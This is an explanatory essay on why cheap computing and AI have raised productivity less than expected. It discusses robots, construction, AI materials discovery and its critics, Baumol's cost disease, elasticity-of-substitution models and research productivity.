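Acemoglu and colleagues don't settle how much of the falling output they found was due to imports. Their method only compares industries with each other, so it can't detect gains that every industry shared. Their study is therefore weak evidence against the time savings in valve factories, but good evidence that those savings did not lead to the broad expansion of output expected from a productivity revolution.

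### Industrial robots so far

A typical industrial robot is an arm that repeats a programmed movement to do a task such as welding a car door. Factories had about 4.7 million robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Cheap computing made robots easier to program and control, but a factory still has to buy the arm and usually needs equipment to deliver each part to the right place.

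In *Robots at work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They estimate that the growing use of robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker, or roughly 5 percent over 14 years. They also found that robots raised total factor productivity and lowered prices, as one would expect from a technology that cuts costs.

Newer evidence makes that estimate look high. In *Do robots boost productivity?*, Schneider (2025) collected more than 1,800 estimates from 85 studies and concluded that robots had so far given productivity a small boost at best. He found strong signs of publication bias, meaning researchers and journals were more likely to publish results that showed a benefit. He also found signs of diminishing returns, perhaps because factories gave robots the most suitable jobs first.

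Comparing firms with and without robots can exaggerate the benefit as well. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots between 1990 and 2016 were already larger and more productive than the rest. *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes* tries to separate the effect of robots from such differences, and still finds that robots raised output per worker in French firms and led to job losses. Robots therefore probably help the firms that use them, but their effect on whole economies has been modest.

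### Construction went backwards

*The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022) reports that value added per worker in US construction was about 40 percent lower in 2020 than in 1970. Over that period, builders gained computer-aided design, laser measuring tools and scheduling software. Factories, like builders, assemble large objects from standard materials, but output per worker in manufacturing grew more than ninefold between 1950 and 2020, partly because the figures count improvements in computer quality as extra output.

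As with computers, measured productivity in construction depends heavily on the price index. Until 1969, construction prices rose at the same rate as prices in general. From 1970 they rose 5.5 percent a year, compared with 3.4 percent for the whole economy, so by 2020 they had risen about 2.7-fold relative to other prices. When Goolsbee and Syverson use the general price index instead, construction productivity grows almost as fast as productivity in the whole economy. The decline is therefore real only if buildings of the same quality really became that much more expensive. Statisticians may have missed improvements such as better insulation, in which case some of the price increase reflects higher quality.

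Counting houses avoids this problem. Goolsbee and Syverson found that homes built per worker were flat or falling over several decades. Houses may have improved since 1970, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion. The Richmond Fed's *Five Decades of Decline* (2025) cites an estimate that unmeasured quality lowered the official growth rate by at most half a percentage point a year. Correcting for that would leave construction productivity roughly flat or falling slowly, far behind the rest of the economy.

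Capital per worker grew slightly faster in construction than in the economy as a whole, so a lack of equipment doesn't explain the industry's falling productivity. The timing of software investment doesn't point to a lack of software either. Official accounts record no investment in software or research by construction firms before 1970, when their productivity was rising. After that, these firms built up such assets faster than the rest of the economy, and their productivity fell. Software is unlikely to have caused the decline, but it wasn't enough to prevent it.

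One plausible cause is land-use regulation. If large projects are hard to get approved, builders take on small ones, and firms stay too small to spread the cost of new methods over many houses. The Richmond Fed reports a 2024 estimate by Leonardo D'Amico and colleagues that construction productivity could be 60 percent higher if construction firms were as large as those in manufacturing. That estimate comes from an economic model, but the researchers also found that builders were smaller and less productive in places with stricter rules. Regulation explains less well why construction productivity also fell between 1996 and 2019 in 16 of 29 countries with comparable data, since other countries have different rules.

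### Millions of predicted crystals

Computer searches for new materials have a better starting point than searches for new drugs, because physicists know the equations that govern how atoms bond. But solving them for one crystal takes a lot of computing, and there are billions of possible crystals. In 2023, Google DeepMind announced GNoME, a model that learned to approximate the solutions.

GNoME generates candidate crystals, for example by swapping elements in known ones, and a neural network estimates the energy of each. Researchers run the full calculation only on the most promising candidates and add the results to the network's training data, which makes its later estimates more accurate. The program counts a crystal as stable if it has less energy than any mixture of other known compounds made from the same atoms. Otherwise the crystal could release energy by turning into that mixture.

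Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, says that GNoME found 2.2 million new materials and predicted that 380,000 of them were the most stable. Scientists previously knew of about 48,000 stable materials, 20,000 from experiments and 28,000 from earlier calculations. The new list includes more than 500 possible lithium-ion conductors, which might improve batteries. Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science programme, equates the release of the list with 800 years of progress. That comparison counts predicted crystals as equal to ones that have been made and tested, though Kohli acknowledges that laboratories still have to make and test the new ones.

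By the time of the 2023 announcement, other researchers had independently made 736 of the crystals GNoME had predicted, which is good evidence that many of its predictions are sound. But when the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024, they found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements that few manufacturers would want to use.

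### The A-Lab and its critics

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California built the A-Lab to make predicted materials automatically. Software trained on published recipes chooses the ingredients, and robots mix the powders and heat them in a furnace. The system then measures how the product scatters X-rays, which reveals the arrangement of its atoms. If the product contains too little of the intended material, the system tries another recipe.

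In 2023 the team reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds, out of 58 targets, in 17 days. A group of chemists including Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that none of the 41 was new. They thought about two thirds were probably known compounds whose atoms are arranged less regularly than in the predicted crystals.

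The chemists' objection also applies to predictions such as GNoME's. The calculations describe crystals at absolute zero, with each kind of atom in its own fixed positions. At high temperatures, two similar metals may share the same positions at random, because disorder itself makes a material more stable. If two kinds of atom share a position equally, the gain is

k × T × ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. In a furnace at 1,000°C this comes to about 0.08 electronvolts for each shared position. Competing crystals often differ by only a few hundredths of an electronvolt per atom, so disorder can easily decide which one forms.

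Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab project, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, but maintained that the laboratory had shown that robots could make the compounds on their own. This is a fair defence of the robots, but it doesn't support the claim of new materials, because the software couldn't reliably tell whether a synthesis had succeeded.

One laboratory working at the A-Lab's pace would need about 300 years to try all 380,000 of GNoME's most stable crystals, even if every attempt worked. It could try the 500 possible lithium conductors in about five months, so a good way to choose among predictions is more useful than a longer list of them.

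### What self-driving laboratories have produced

The A-Lab is one of several self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses each experiment based on earlier results and machines carry it out. These laboratories work best when the result is easy to measure. In 2020, for example, a group led by Andrew Cooper at the University of Liverpool had a mobile robot search for mixtures that use light to produce hydrogen from water. The robot could compare mixtures simply by measuring the hydrogen each one produced. In eight days it ran 688 experiments and found a mixture six times as active as the one it started with.

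In *New materials can cost 10 years and up to $100 million*, Krause (2026) writes that his company, Radical AI, found 300 alloys in 16 weeks, while researchers had reported experiments on only 3,493 alloys of that type in 22 years. By these figures, his laboratory works about six times as fast as the whole field did on average, but the counts include alloys that may have no use. Krause also says that one of the company's materials for hypersonic vehicles outperformed the industry's best, and cites tests by the Purdue Applied Research Institute. This test result is more relevant than the number of alloys, though a material that tests well is still far from being used in production parts.

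In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or findings of a 2024 paper on AI in ordinary materials research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. In it, an MIT doctoral student had reported large gains in discoveries and patents at a company laboratory that gave its scientists an AI tool. The paper's figures still circulate, but they are not reliable evidence.

The ten years and $100 million in Krause's title also need some caution. He attributes them to IBM Research, and his company sells a way to reduce both. In 2011, the US government's Materials Genome Initiative said it typically took 10 to 20 years to get from the first research to the first use, which supports the ten years but not the $100 million.

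Finding the material takes only part of that time. A manufacturer also has to learn to make it by the tonne and show that it lasts. If a battery has to survive 1,000 cycles, and each cycle of charging and discharging takes four hours, the test takes more than five months. Engineers can shorten some tests by using higher temperatures or faster charging, but then they have to show that the battery wears out the same way it would in normal use.

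## Why has cheap computing not raised economic growth in proportion?

Computers helped American valve makers cut metal much faster, but gains like this are hard to find in the figures for whole economies. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that they were missing from the productivity statistics. By then American firms had been buying computers for about thirty years, yet output per hour of work was growing only about half as fast as before 1973.

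### The record since Solow's remark

The table shows how fast output per hour has grown in American business outside farming. The last two rows come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and the earlier ones are rounded.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
| --- | --- |
| 1947–1973 | about 2.8% |
| 1973–1995 | about 1.5% |
| 1995–2005 | nearly 3% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
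| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |

For a while, the rise in US productivity growth after 1995 seemed to resolve Solow's paradox. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, calculated in 2000 that making and using computers accounted for about two thirds of the rise. But productivity growth slowed again after 2005, although computing kept getting cheaper. Productivity had also grown fast between 1947 and 1973, before most offices had a computer.

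The latest figures are better. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, revised up from 3.6 percent and the fastest since 2020. Output grew while hours worked stayed the same. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, points out that quarterly figures are volatile. The increase over the whole year was 2.4 percent. She also reports that economists and policymakers expect large gains from spending on AI, so they don't think most of those gains have arrived yet.

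Growth since 2019 has been clearly faster than in the years before, but it is close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947. AI can explain only part of the improvement, because the period began three years before ChatGPT came out. In manufacturing, which the bureau measures somewhat differently, output per hour has grown only 0.3 percent a year since 2019.

### Missed, late or small

Economic statistics may miss much of what computers contribute. Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz argue that national accounts may understate AI's contribution when it saves time or improves quality, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026). For example, GDP doesn't rise when a free phone map saves a driver ten minutes.

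But statisticians missed things before 2005 too, so the omissions can explain the slowdown only if they became much larger. Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago tested this in 2017. He found that productivity had slowed in dozens of countries, and that the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how much digital technology a country made or used. Estimates of what free digital services were worth to Americans also fell far short of the roughly $3 trillion a year that the slowdown had cost.

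Another explanation is that firms need time to reorganise around computers, as factories did when they switched from steam to electricity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, and the first owners to switch often just replaced the engine with a large electric motor. They gained much more once each machine had its own motor and they could arrange the floor to suit the work, but that often required a new building. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about half of American factories' mechanical power by 1920. The economic historian Paul David called the change "a long-delayed and far from automatic business" (quoted in Rinehart, 2026).

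Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson add that reorganising can make productivity look worse at first. While employees redesign their work and learn new software, they produce less, and statisticians don't count what they are building as investment. When the effort pays off, productivity looks too high. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* makes a similar point about AI, noting that earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data. Delay explains well why the computer boom came as late as 1995, but less well why it ended after ten years.

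Computers also account for a small share of the economy. Economists usually estimate how much an input contributes to growth by multiplying its growth rate by the share of all income that goes to its owners. For computers, that share has been between 3 and 4.3 percent since the late 1980s, according to a chart that Jones showed in May 2026.

Even a small share can make a large contribution to growth. If the share had been 3 percent throughout, a hundred-million-fold increase in computing would have multiplied output by (10⁸)^0.03, or 1.74. Over fifty years that is 1.1 percent a year, about half of the growth in US income per person. This estimate is probably too high, because official price indexes for computers have fallen more slowly than the cost of a transistor, and estimates based on them are lower. But steady growth of 2 percent is still compatible with a large contribution from computing.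 Jones raises the possibility that inventions like electricity and computers only kept growth from slowing.

A fast-growing industry can stay small if its prices fall quickly. The American AI economy is growing by an estimated 2,000 percent a year, but this growth is largely invisible in GDP, according to a paper described in Import AI, a newsletter on AI research. If customers used 21 times as much AI as a year earlier, but its price fell 13-fold, as Roodman and Bye found for AI with a fixed test score, they would spend only about 60 percent more.

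The small share explains why growth didn't rise in proportion to computing. But the share itself also needs explaining, because one might expect firms to use something for almost everything once it becomes a hundred million times more abundant.

### Weak links

A weak link is an essential task that improves slowly and so limits the output of the whole process. The economist Michael Kremer built a model around this idea in 1993 and named it after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. However well the shuttle's other parts worked, they couldn't make up for a leaking seal. In Jones's more ordinary example from research, a computer can quickly invert a matrix, a step in solving many equations at once, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

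The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. If one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, people use about σ percent more of it relative to the other. When σ is 0, they need the two in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels. When σ is between 0 and 1, they can adjust the mix but still need some of both. When σ is above 1, they can do without either one if they have enough of the other.

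To see what this implies for computing, divide all the work in an economy into the tasks that become cheap, X, and everything else, Z. Output Y is then

Y^(−ρ) = a × X^(−ρ) + b × Z^(−ρ), where ρ = (1 − σ) / σ,

and *a* and *b* are the weights of the two groups. If σ is below 1, ρ is positive, so the X term shrinks as X grows.

Four steps lead to the value of making X infinitely abundant:

1. In a competitive market, an input earns what its last unit adds to output. The share of income that goes to X is therefore s = a × (X/Y)^(−ρ).
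2. The X term thus equals s × Y^(−ρ), and the Z term must equal the rest, (1 − s) × Y^(−ρ).
3. As X grows without limit, its term falls to zero. The Z term doesn't change if Z stays fixed.
4. The new output Y′ therefore satisfies Y′^(−ρ) = (1 − s) × Y^(−ρ), which gives

Y′ / Y = (1 − s)^(−σ / (1 − σ)).

At σ = 0.5 this becomes 1 / (1 − s), which programmers know as Amdahl's law. If a program spends 2 percent of its time on one step, a processor that did the step instantly would make the program only 2 percent faster. The table shows the gain in output for other values.

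| Share of income (*s*) | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| One third | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| 50% | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

In every column, an infinite amount of something that earns 2 percent of income adds little to output. For larger shares, the gain depends heavily on σ.

Jones's published examples use different values of σ. In his May 2026 slides, he says that infinite software would make Americans 2 percent richer, since software is 2 percent of GDP. He doesn't state σ there, but the formula gives that answer only if σ is 0.5. According to Conversable Economist, he also calculates in his essay that GDP would rise by 19 percent if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which he counts as 50 percent of inputs. That result requires a σ of 0.2, whereas with a σ of 0.5 output would double.

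*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, March 2026) estimates that automating all cognitive work would raise GDP by 18 percent, though its formula gives 19. It counts cognitive labour as a third of GDP and sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. In slides from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti had set σ at 0.5 and got a gain of 50 percent. Lowering σ therefore cut the estimate by nearly two thirds.

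Jones and Tonetti base the lower value of σ on research into how easily machines replace workers. A 2022 review of many such studies found an average elasticity of 0.3, while two recent papers found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They argue that σ must be lower than these estimates, because the estimates also include tasks passing from workers to machines, which makes substitution look easier. Their argument supports a σ well below 1, but doesn't establish whether it is 0.2 or 0.5.

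The formula also leaves out what people do after their work is automated. Suppose that cognitive workers, manual workers and machines each earn a third of income, and that σ is 0.3. Unlimited cognitive labour raises output by 19 percent if the cognitive workers then do nothing. If they all take manual jobs and do them as well as existing manual workers, the manual workforce doubles and output rises by 48 percent. Weak links still limit the gain, but less than the formula implies.

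### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s William Baumol described how weak links affect prices and jobs. A Beethoven string quartet takes four musicians about as long to play now as it did in 1800. Musicians' pay has still risen with everyone else's, because otherwise they would take other jobs. Concerts have therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods. This rise in the relative cost of work whose productivity grows slowly is called Baumol's cost disease.

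Suppose an economy has 100 workers, each of whom can make one unit of goods or provide one unit of care. People always want equal amounts of the two. The table shows what happens as factory workers become more productive and care workers don't.

| Goods made per factory worker | Workers in factories | Workers in care | Units of each produced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
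| 100 | 1.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

The first tenfold improvement in factories raises living standards by 82 percent, the second by 9 percent and the third by 1 percent. Factories keep improving at the same rate, but fewer and fewer people work in them, so each improvement adds less. Real consumers are more flexible than this example assumes, so the effect is weaker in practice. William Nordhaus still found the same pattern in American industries between 1948 and 2001. Relative prices rose where productivity grew slowly, and the growing share of those industries lowered overall productivity growth.

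Aghion, Jones and Jones apply Baumol's idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They argue that growth may depend more on what is essential and hard to improve than on what people and machines do well.

The same mechanism can keep computers' share of income small. If σ is 0.5 and the price of computing falls tenfold, firms use about 3.2 times as much computing and spend about a third as much on it. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of business income going to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. They take this as a sign that σ is below 1.

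The share fell, which supports them, but it fell surprisingly little. Coyle and Hampton found that computation became about a hundred times cheaper between 2000 and 2022. With σ at 0.3 and no new uses for computers, that should have cut the share about 25-fold, from 4.3 percent to less than 0.2 percent. A fall to 3.0 percent would imply a σ of about 0.92. Even if the price of all the equipment in the share had fallen only tenfold, σ would be 0.84.

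This is probably because firms kept finding new work for computers, such as running online shops. Cheaper computing lowers spending on old uses, but new uses add spending. The income share reflects only the combined effect, so it is poor evidence of how far σ is below 1.

### Machines on more and more tasks

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much growth has come from machines taking over new tasks. In their model, each task can be done by people or by machines, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) then has two parts:

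TFP growth = baseline + machines' share of income × machines' lead.

The baseline includes both people's improvement at their tasks and everything else that raises productivity, such as better products. The lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs.

They took output, labour and income shares from official statistics. Those statistics don't record which tasks firms have automated, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches for sources and writes a report. It listed 100 or more essential tasks in each industry and estimated how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By its estimates, machines did 33 percent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over an average of 1.7 percent of the tasks people still did.

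The calculation for private business goes as follows:

1. Output per worker, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew 2.3 percent a year.
2. As machines take over tasks, people concentrate on the remaining ones, which raises output per worker. With σ at 0.3, this contributes 1.7 / (1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 points.
3. That leaves a baseline of about −0.1 percent a year.
4. TFP grew 1.2 percent a year, so machines must account for about 1.3 points. They earned 35 percent of income, which means that they improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people (before rounding).

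The finding that people hardly improved excludes gains from education, which official statistics already count separately. Jones and Tonetti argue that a graduate today would probably be little better than a graduate in 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer.

A firm switches a task from a worker to a machine when the machine's cost falls to the worker's, so the switch itself saves nothing. If a clerk and a machine can each process an invoice for $2, the firm gains only later, when the machine's cost has fallen to $1 and a clerk would still cost about $2.

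Jones and Tonetti measure this gain by calculating how much TFP growth would have been lost if machines had improved just as fast but had taken over no new tasks after the first year of each period. The last column of the table shows the results.

| Sector | Period | TFP growth per year | Machines' lead per year | TFP growth lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private business | 1950–2023 | 1.2% | 3.6 points | 87% |
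| Farming | 1950–2021 | 3.3% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers and electronics | 1987–2017 | 12.8% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| Retail | 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 8.5 points | 50% |
| Publishing, including software | 1987–2017 | 1.8% | 3.8 points | 50% |

(These are logarithmic rates. The 12.8 percent for computers is 13.7 percent in ordinary terms, and the slower rates barely change. The figures also measure value added, which leaves out purchased inputs such as fertiliser and feed. The USDA, which includes them, puts farming's TFP growth at about 1.5 percent a year.)

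Freezing automation in 1950 removes so much growth because machines would have become extremely good at only a fixed set of tasks. As in Baumol's example, those tasks would have become so cheap that machines' share of private business income would have fallen from 42 percent to nearly zero. Further improvements to the machines would then have added almost nothing to output.

The loss is larger for private business than for the individual industries mainly because the freeze begins in 1950, 37 years earlier than in most of them. The freeze in farming also begins in 1950, but farm machines earned a larger share of income and had a smaller lead, so their share would have fallen less.

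The 87 percent covers tractors, looms and every other machine as well as computers, so it doesn't measure what computing contributed. But the same reasoning applies to computing. Making a payroll program a thousand times faster saves little if it already finishes in a few seconds. Using computers for work that people still do by hand, such as checking invoices, can save much more.

### How solid is the 87 percent?

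Jones and Tonetti choose the value of σ rather than estimating it, and their result depends heavily on that choice. At σ = 0.1, freezing automation would have removed 57 percent of TFP growth in private business. At σ = 0.5, it would have removed 134 percent, so productivity would have fallen. They discussed their work in an online talk in February 2026, between the two versions of their calculation. Balsinde's summary of the talk, *Past Automation and Future AI*, gives automation's share of past growth as "around half".

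ChatGPT's estimates matter even more. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called them the key "weak link" in their results and said that they planned to improve them. In the March version, assuming that firms automated tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated cuts machines' lead in private business from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The paper gives no figure for the lost growth in that case, but almost all TFP growth could then have come from the baseline. An error of that size is plausible, because the estimates depend on judgments such as what fraction of "management of the factory" machines had taken over by 1987.

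Two further assumptions probably matter less. Jones and Tonetti assume that firms automate tasks with above-average labour costs first. This is plausible, since machines often do well at tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, and badly at tasks people find easy, such as walking. They also assume that machines would have improved just as quickly if firms had automated no new tasks, although engineers would then have had less reason to improve the machines.

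A good deal of past growth therefore probably came from machines taking over more tasks, but the 87 percent is only a rough estimate. The reasoning behind it is also consistent with the calculation for computers' income share, which suggested that new uses had kept the share from collapsing.

### Is a growth explosion on its way?

If σ were above 1, the weak-link argument would reverse. Firms would replace other inputs with computing as it got cheaper, computing would earn a growing share of income, and economic growth would keep accelerating. Nordhaus looked for signs of this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He defines an economic singularity as a point after which growth accelerates sharply as improvements in computing spread through the economy.

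On the demand side, Nordhaus found that consumers weren't spending a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fell fastest, which suggests that demand responds too weakly to falling prices for digital goods to dominate the economy. On the supply side, an approaching singularity should make productivity and the amount of capital per unit of output grow ever faster, but neither was doing so. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising, as the theory predicts, but so slowly that Nordhaus put a singularity about a century away at the earliest.

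More recent figures are mixed. Productivity growth has picked up since 2019, but only to about its long-run average. Labour's share of output in American business outside farming fell to 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Machines replacing workers faster than before would have this effect, but economists have also blamed weaker competition and other causes. In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of private business income rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023. At that pace, it would reach 100 percent in about another 150 years.

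These tests are better evidence that a growth explosion hasn't started than that one won't. They extend trends from decades in which computers took over a few tasks at a time. If AI became able to do most of the remaining tasks within a few years, productivity and income shares would change only after firms put it to use, so the tests would give little warning.

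## Do human researchers and physical experiments limit what computing can add?

Computers have only partly taken over research. They do nearly all of the arithmetic, but people still choose most of the questions, and experiments that wait for mice to grow old take as long as they did in 1970. By one well-known measure, American research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s without making productivity grow any faster. AI has recently made new ideas much easier to generate, and many scientists say they now have more than they can test.

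### More researchers for every doubling

Even Moore's law took a growing number of researchers to sustain. Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculate in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They measure research productivity, which is the rate of technical improvement divided by the number of researchers producing it. If 1,000 researchers raise a crop's yield by 2 percent a year, and forty years later the same 2 percent takes 10,000 researchers, research productivity has fallen tenfold.

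Few companies publish how many people work on a given technology, so Bloom and colleagues estimate this number by dividing research spending by the average pay of college-educated men. A company that spends $10 billion when that pay is $100,000 counts as having 100,000 researchers, even if much of the money goes on machines. For diseases, they measure effort by the number of scientific publications and progress by years of life saved. The table's results come from the study's 2017 working-paper version.

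| Field | Period | Growth in research effort | Change in research productivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | fell 18-fold |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | fell 52-fold |
| Corn yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | fell 12-fold |
| Cotton yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | rose 1.7-fold |
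| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | fell 5-fold |
| Cancer, all publications | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | fell 1.2-fold |
| Heart disease, clinical trials only | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | fell 25-fold |
| Whole US economy (TFP) | since the 1930s | 23-fold | fell 41-fold |

Cotton was the one exception, and only when the count includes research on weedkillers and pesticides. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s and less productive after that. Each published clinical trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but with just over one year in 2006.

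Research productivity fell over these decades even though researchers' computers kept improving. Better computers may well have kept it from falling further.

Research productivity fell slightly faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, yet chips improved enormously. To explain this, Bloom and colleagues assume that

research productivity ∝ A^(−β),

where A is the level of a technology and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder as the technology improves. They estimate β at 0.2 for chips, 3.4 for the whole economy and 4.5 for corn (including crop protection). Doubling the transistors on a chip therefore cut research productivity by only 13 percent, while doubling corn yields would cut it about 23-fold.

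In this model, a technology's long-run growth rate is the growth rate of research effort divided by β, which measures how quickly progress gets harder. Research effort on chips grew 6.8 percent a year and their β is 0.2, so the model gives a growth rate of 34 percent a year (a logarithmic rate, close to a doubling every two years). With the whole economy's β, the same growth in effort would have improved chips by 2 percent a year. Chips therefore improved quickly mainly because progress on them got harder slowly, and only to a small extent because the industry hired researchers faster than others did.

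Part of this advantage comes from measuring progress by the number of transistors. If ten times as many transistors make a chip only 26 percent more useful, usefulness grows about 3.5 percent a year and β is about 2, much nearer the figure for the economy.

### What counts as an idea?

Bloom and colleagues treat each idea as a fixed percentage improvement. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that this choice determines the result. The number of transistors added to a chip each year was more than a million times higher in 2014 than in 1971. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, 18 times as many researchers produced more than a million times as many ideas each year, and research productivity rose about 64,000-fold. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues also object that Bloom's study switches measures, using years of life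 for medicine but percentages for crops, although crop yields rose in a straight line.

This is a serious objection to the word "ideas", and Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. The objection matters less for comparing the yearly percentage growth of chips with that of corn or engines, which is the kind of growth the study measures.

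The objection doesn't change the result for corn either. Yields rose by about the same number of bushels every year while effort on seeds grew 23-fold, so researchers' productivity fell about 23-fold even when measured in bushels. The choice of measure matters more in medicine. Guzey and colleagues calculate that productivity fell 1.9-fold if one counts percentage gains in life expectancy, but rose slightly if one assumes that each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last.

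Another objection is that progress may come mostly from new technologies. Guzey and colleagues point out that someone asking the same question a century or two ago would have studied mechanical gears or relays and missed the transistor. Bloom and colleagues answer with the figure for the whole economy, which includes the gains from new inventions. That figure relies on total factor productivity (TFP), which their critics reject as a measure of innovation. TFP is a rough measure, but only an enormous error could hide constant research productivity, which would have required TFP growth to rise 23-fold since the 1930s, to more than 20 percent a year.

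Spending data can't explain why research became less productive, though. Nintil raises the possibility that some chip companies got worse at research. The estimated fall in productivity is 347-fold for Intel alone, but Intel was a small, young company in 1971, with 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending. The lowest estimate for the whole industry is 8-fold. Companies may also duplicate each other's work or spend more on defending their market position.

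### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, has proposed that research gets harder partly because each generation inherits more knowledge than the last, and newcomers have to learn some of it before they can add anything. He calls this the burden of knowledge. Newcomers can study for longer, or learn a narrower field and depend on colleagues for the rest.

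In a 2009 study of American inventors, he found signs of both. The age at which inventors got their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. Teams grew, and inventors became less likely to change fields between patents. Teams had also grown in science. In a 2007 study, he, Stefan Wuchty and Brian Uzzi found that the average science and engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000.

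Each of these trends could have other causes. Expensive equipment and cheap communication both encourage larger teams, and young scientists may start later because they wait longer for a job. Narrower specialisation is harder to explain in those ways, so the burden of knowledge is probably at least one of the causes. But we can't tell from the trends how much of the fall in research productivity it caused.

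Older computers did little to reduce this burden. A search engine can find a paper in a second, but the reader may still need years of training to understand it. An AI system trained on the literature of many fields might help much more. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, suggests that combining such wide knowledge could be one of AI's main advantages in research.

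José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that in 2024 he described the problem to Co-Scientist, the company's AI system for generating hypotheses. Within two days it offered five explanations, and the one it ranked highest was the one his team had reached but not yet published: the bacteria's mobile DNA picks up tails from different viruses and uses them to enter new species. The system had a head start, however, because it had access, as *New Scientist* reported in 2025, to a 2023 paper in which the same team described the DNA taking tails from viruses.

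In another case, Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two candidates from his own reading, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on living human liver cells, neither of his worked, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are too few to show that the system chooses better than an expert, but its choices were clearly worth testing.

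Penadés's decade of work also included the experiments that established the answer. Co-Scientist could have saved his team years by suggesting that answer at the start, but they would still have had to grow the bacteria to test it.

### Amdahl's law for a research project

Suppose a project takes ten months, three for reading, planning and analysis and seven for experiments. If a computer did the first part instantly, the project would still take seven months, so the laboratory could finish 10/7, or 1.43, times as many projects. This is Amdahl's law again: if a share *f* of the time becomes instant, the work speeds up by

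1 / (1 − f).

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument about computer programs in 1967. If the machine does its share of the work, *f*, *k* times faster instead of instantly, the overall speed-up is 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*).

Amdahl's law treats the steps of a project as fixed. Benjamin Jones's model lets a laboratory with a fixed budget change how much it does of each task. The gains in his model depend on the share of research tasks that AI can do, how well it does them, and how strong the bottlenecks are, meaning how poorly one task can stand in for another. If AI starts out costing as much as people and then becomes free at a share *f* of the tasks, his formula gives a gain of

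(1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. With σ at 0, this is Amdahl's law.

| Share of time or tasks (*f*) | Ten times faster | Instant | Free in Jones's model, σ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.05 times | 1.05 times | 1.11 times |
| 30% | 1.37 times | 1.43 times | 2.0 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times | 100 times |

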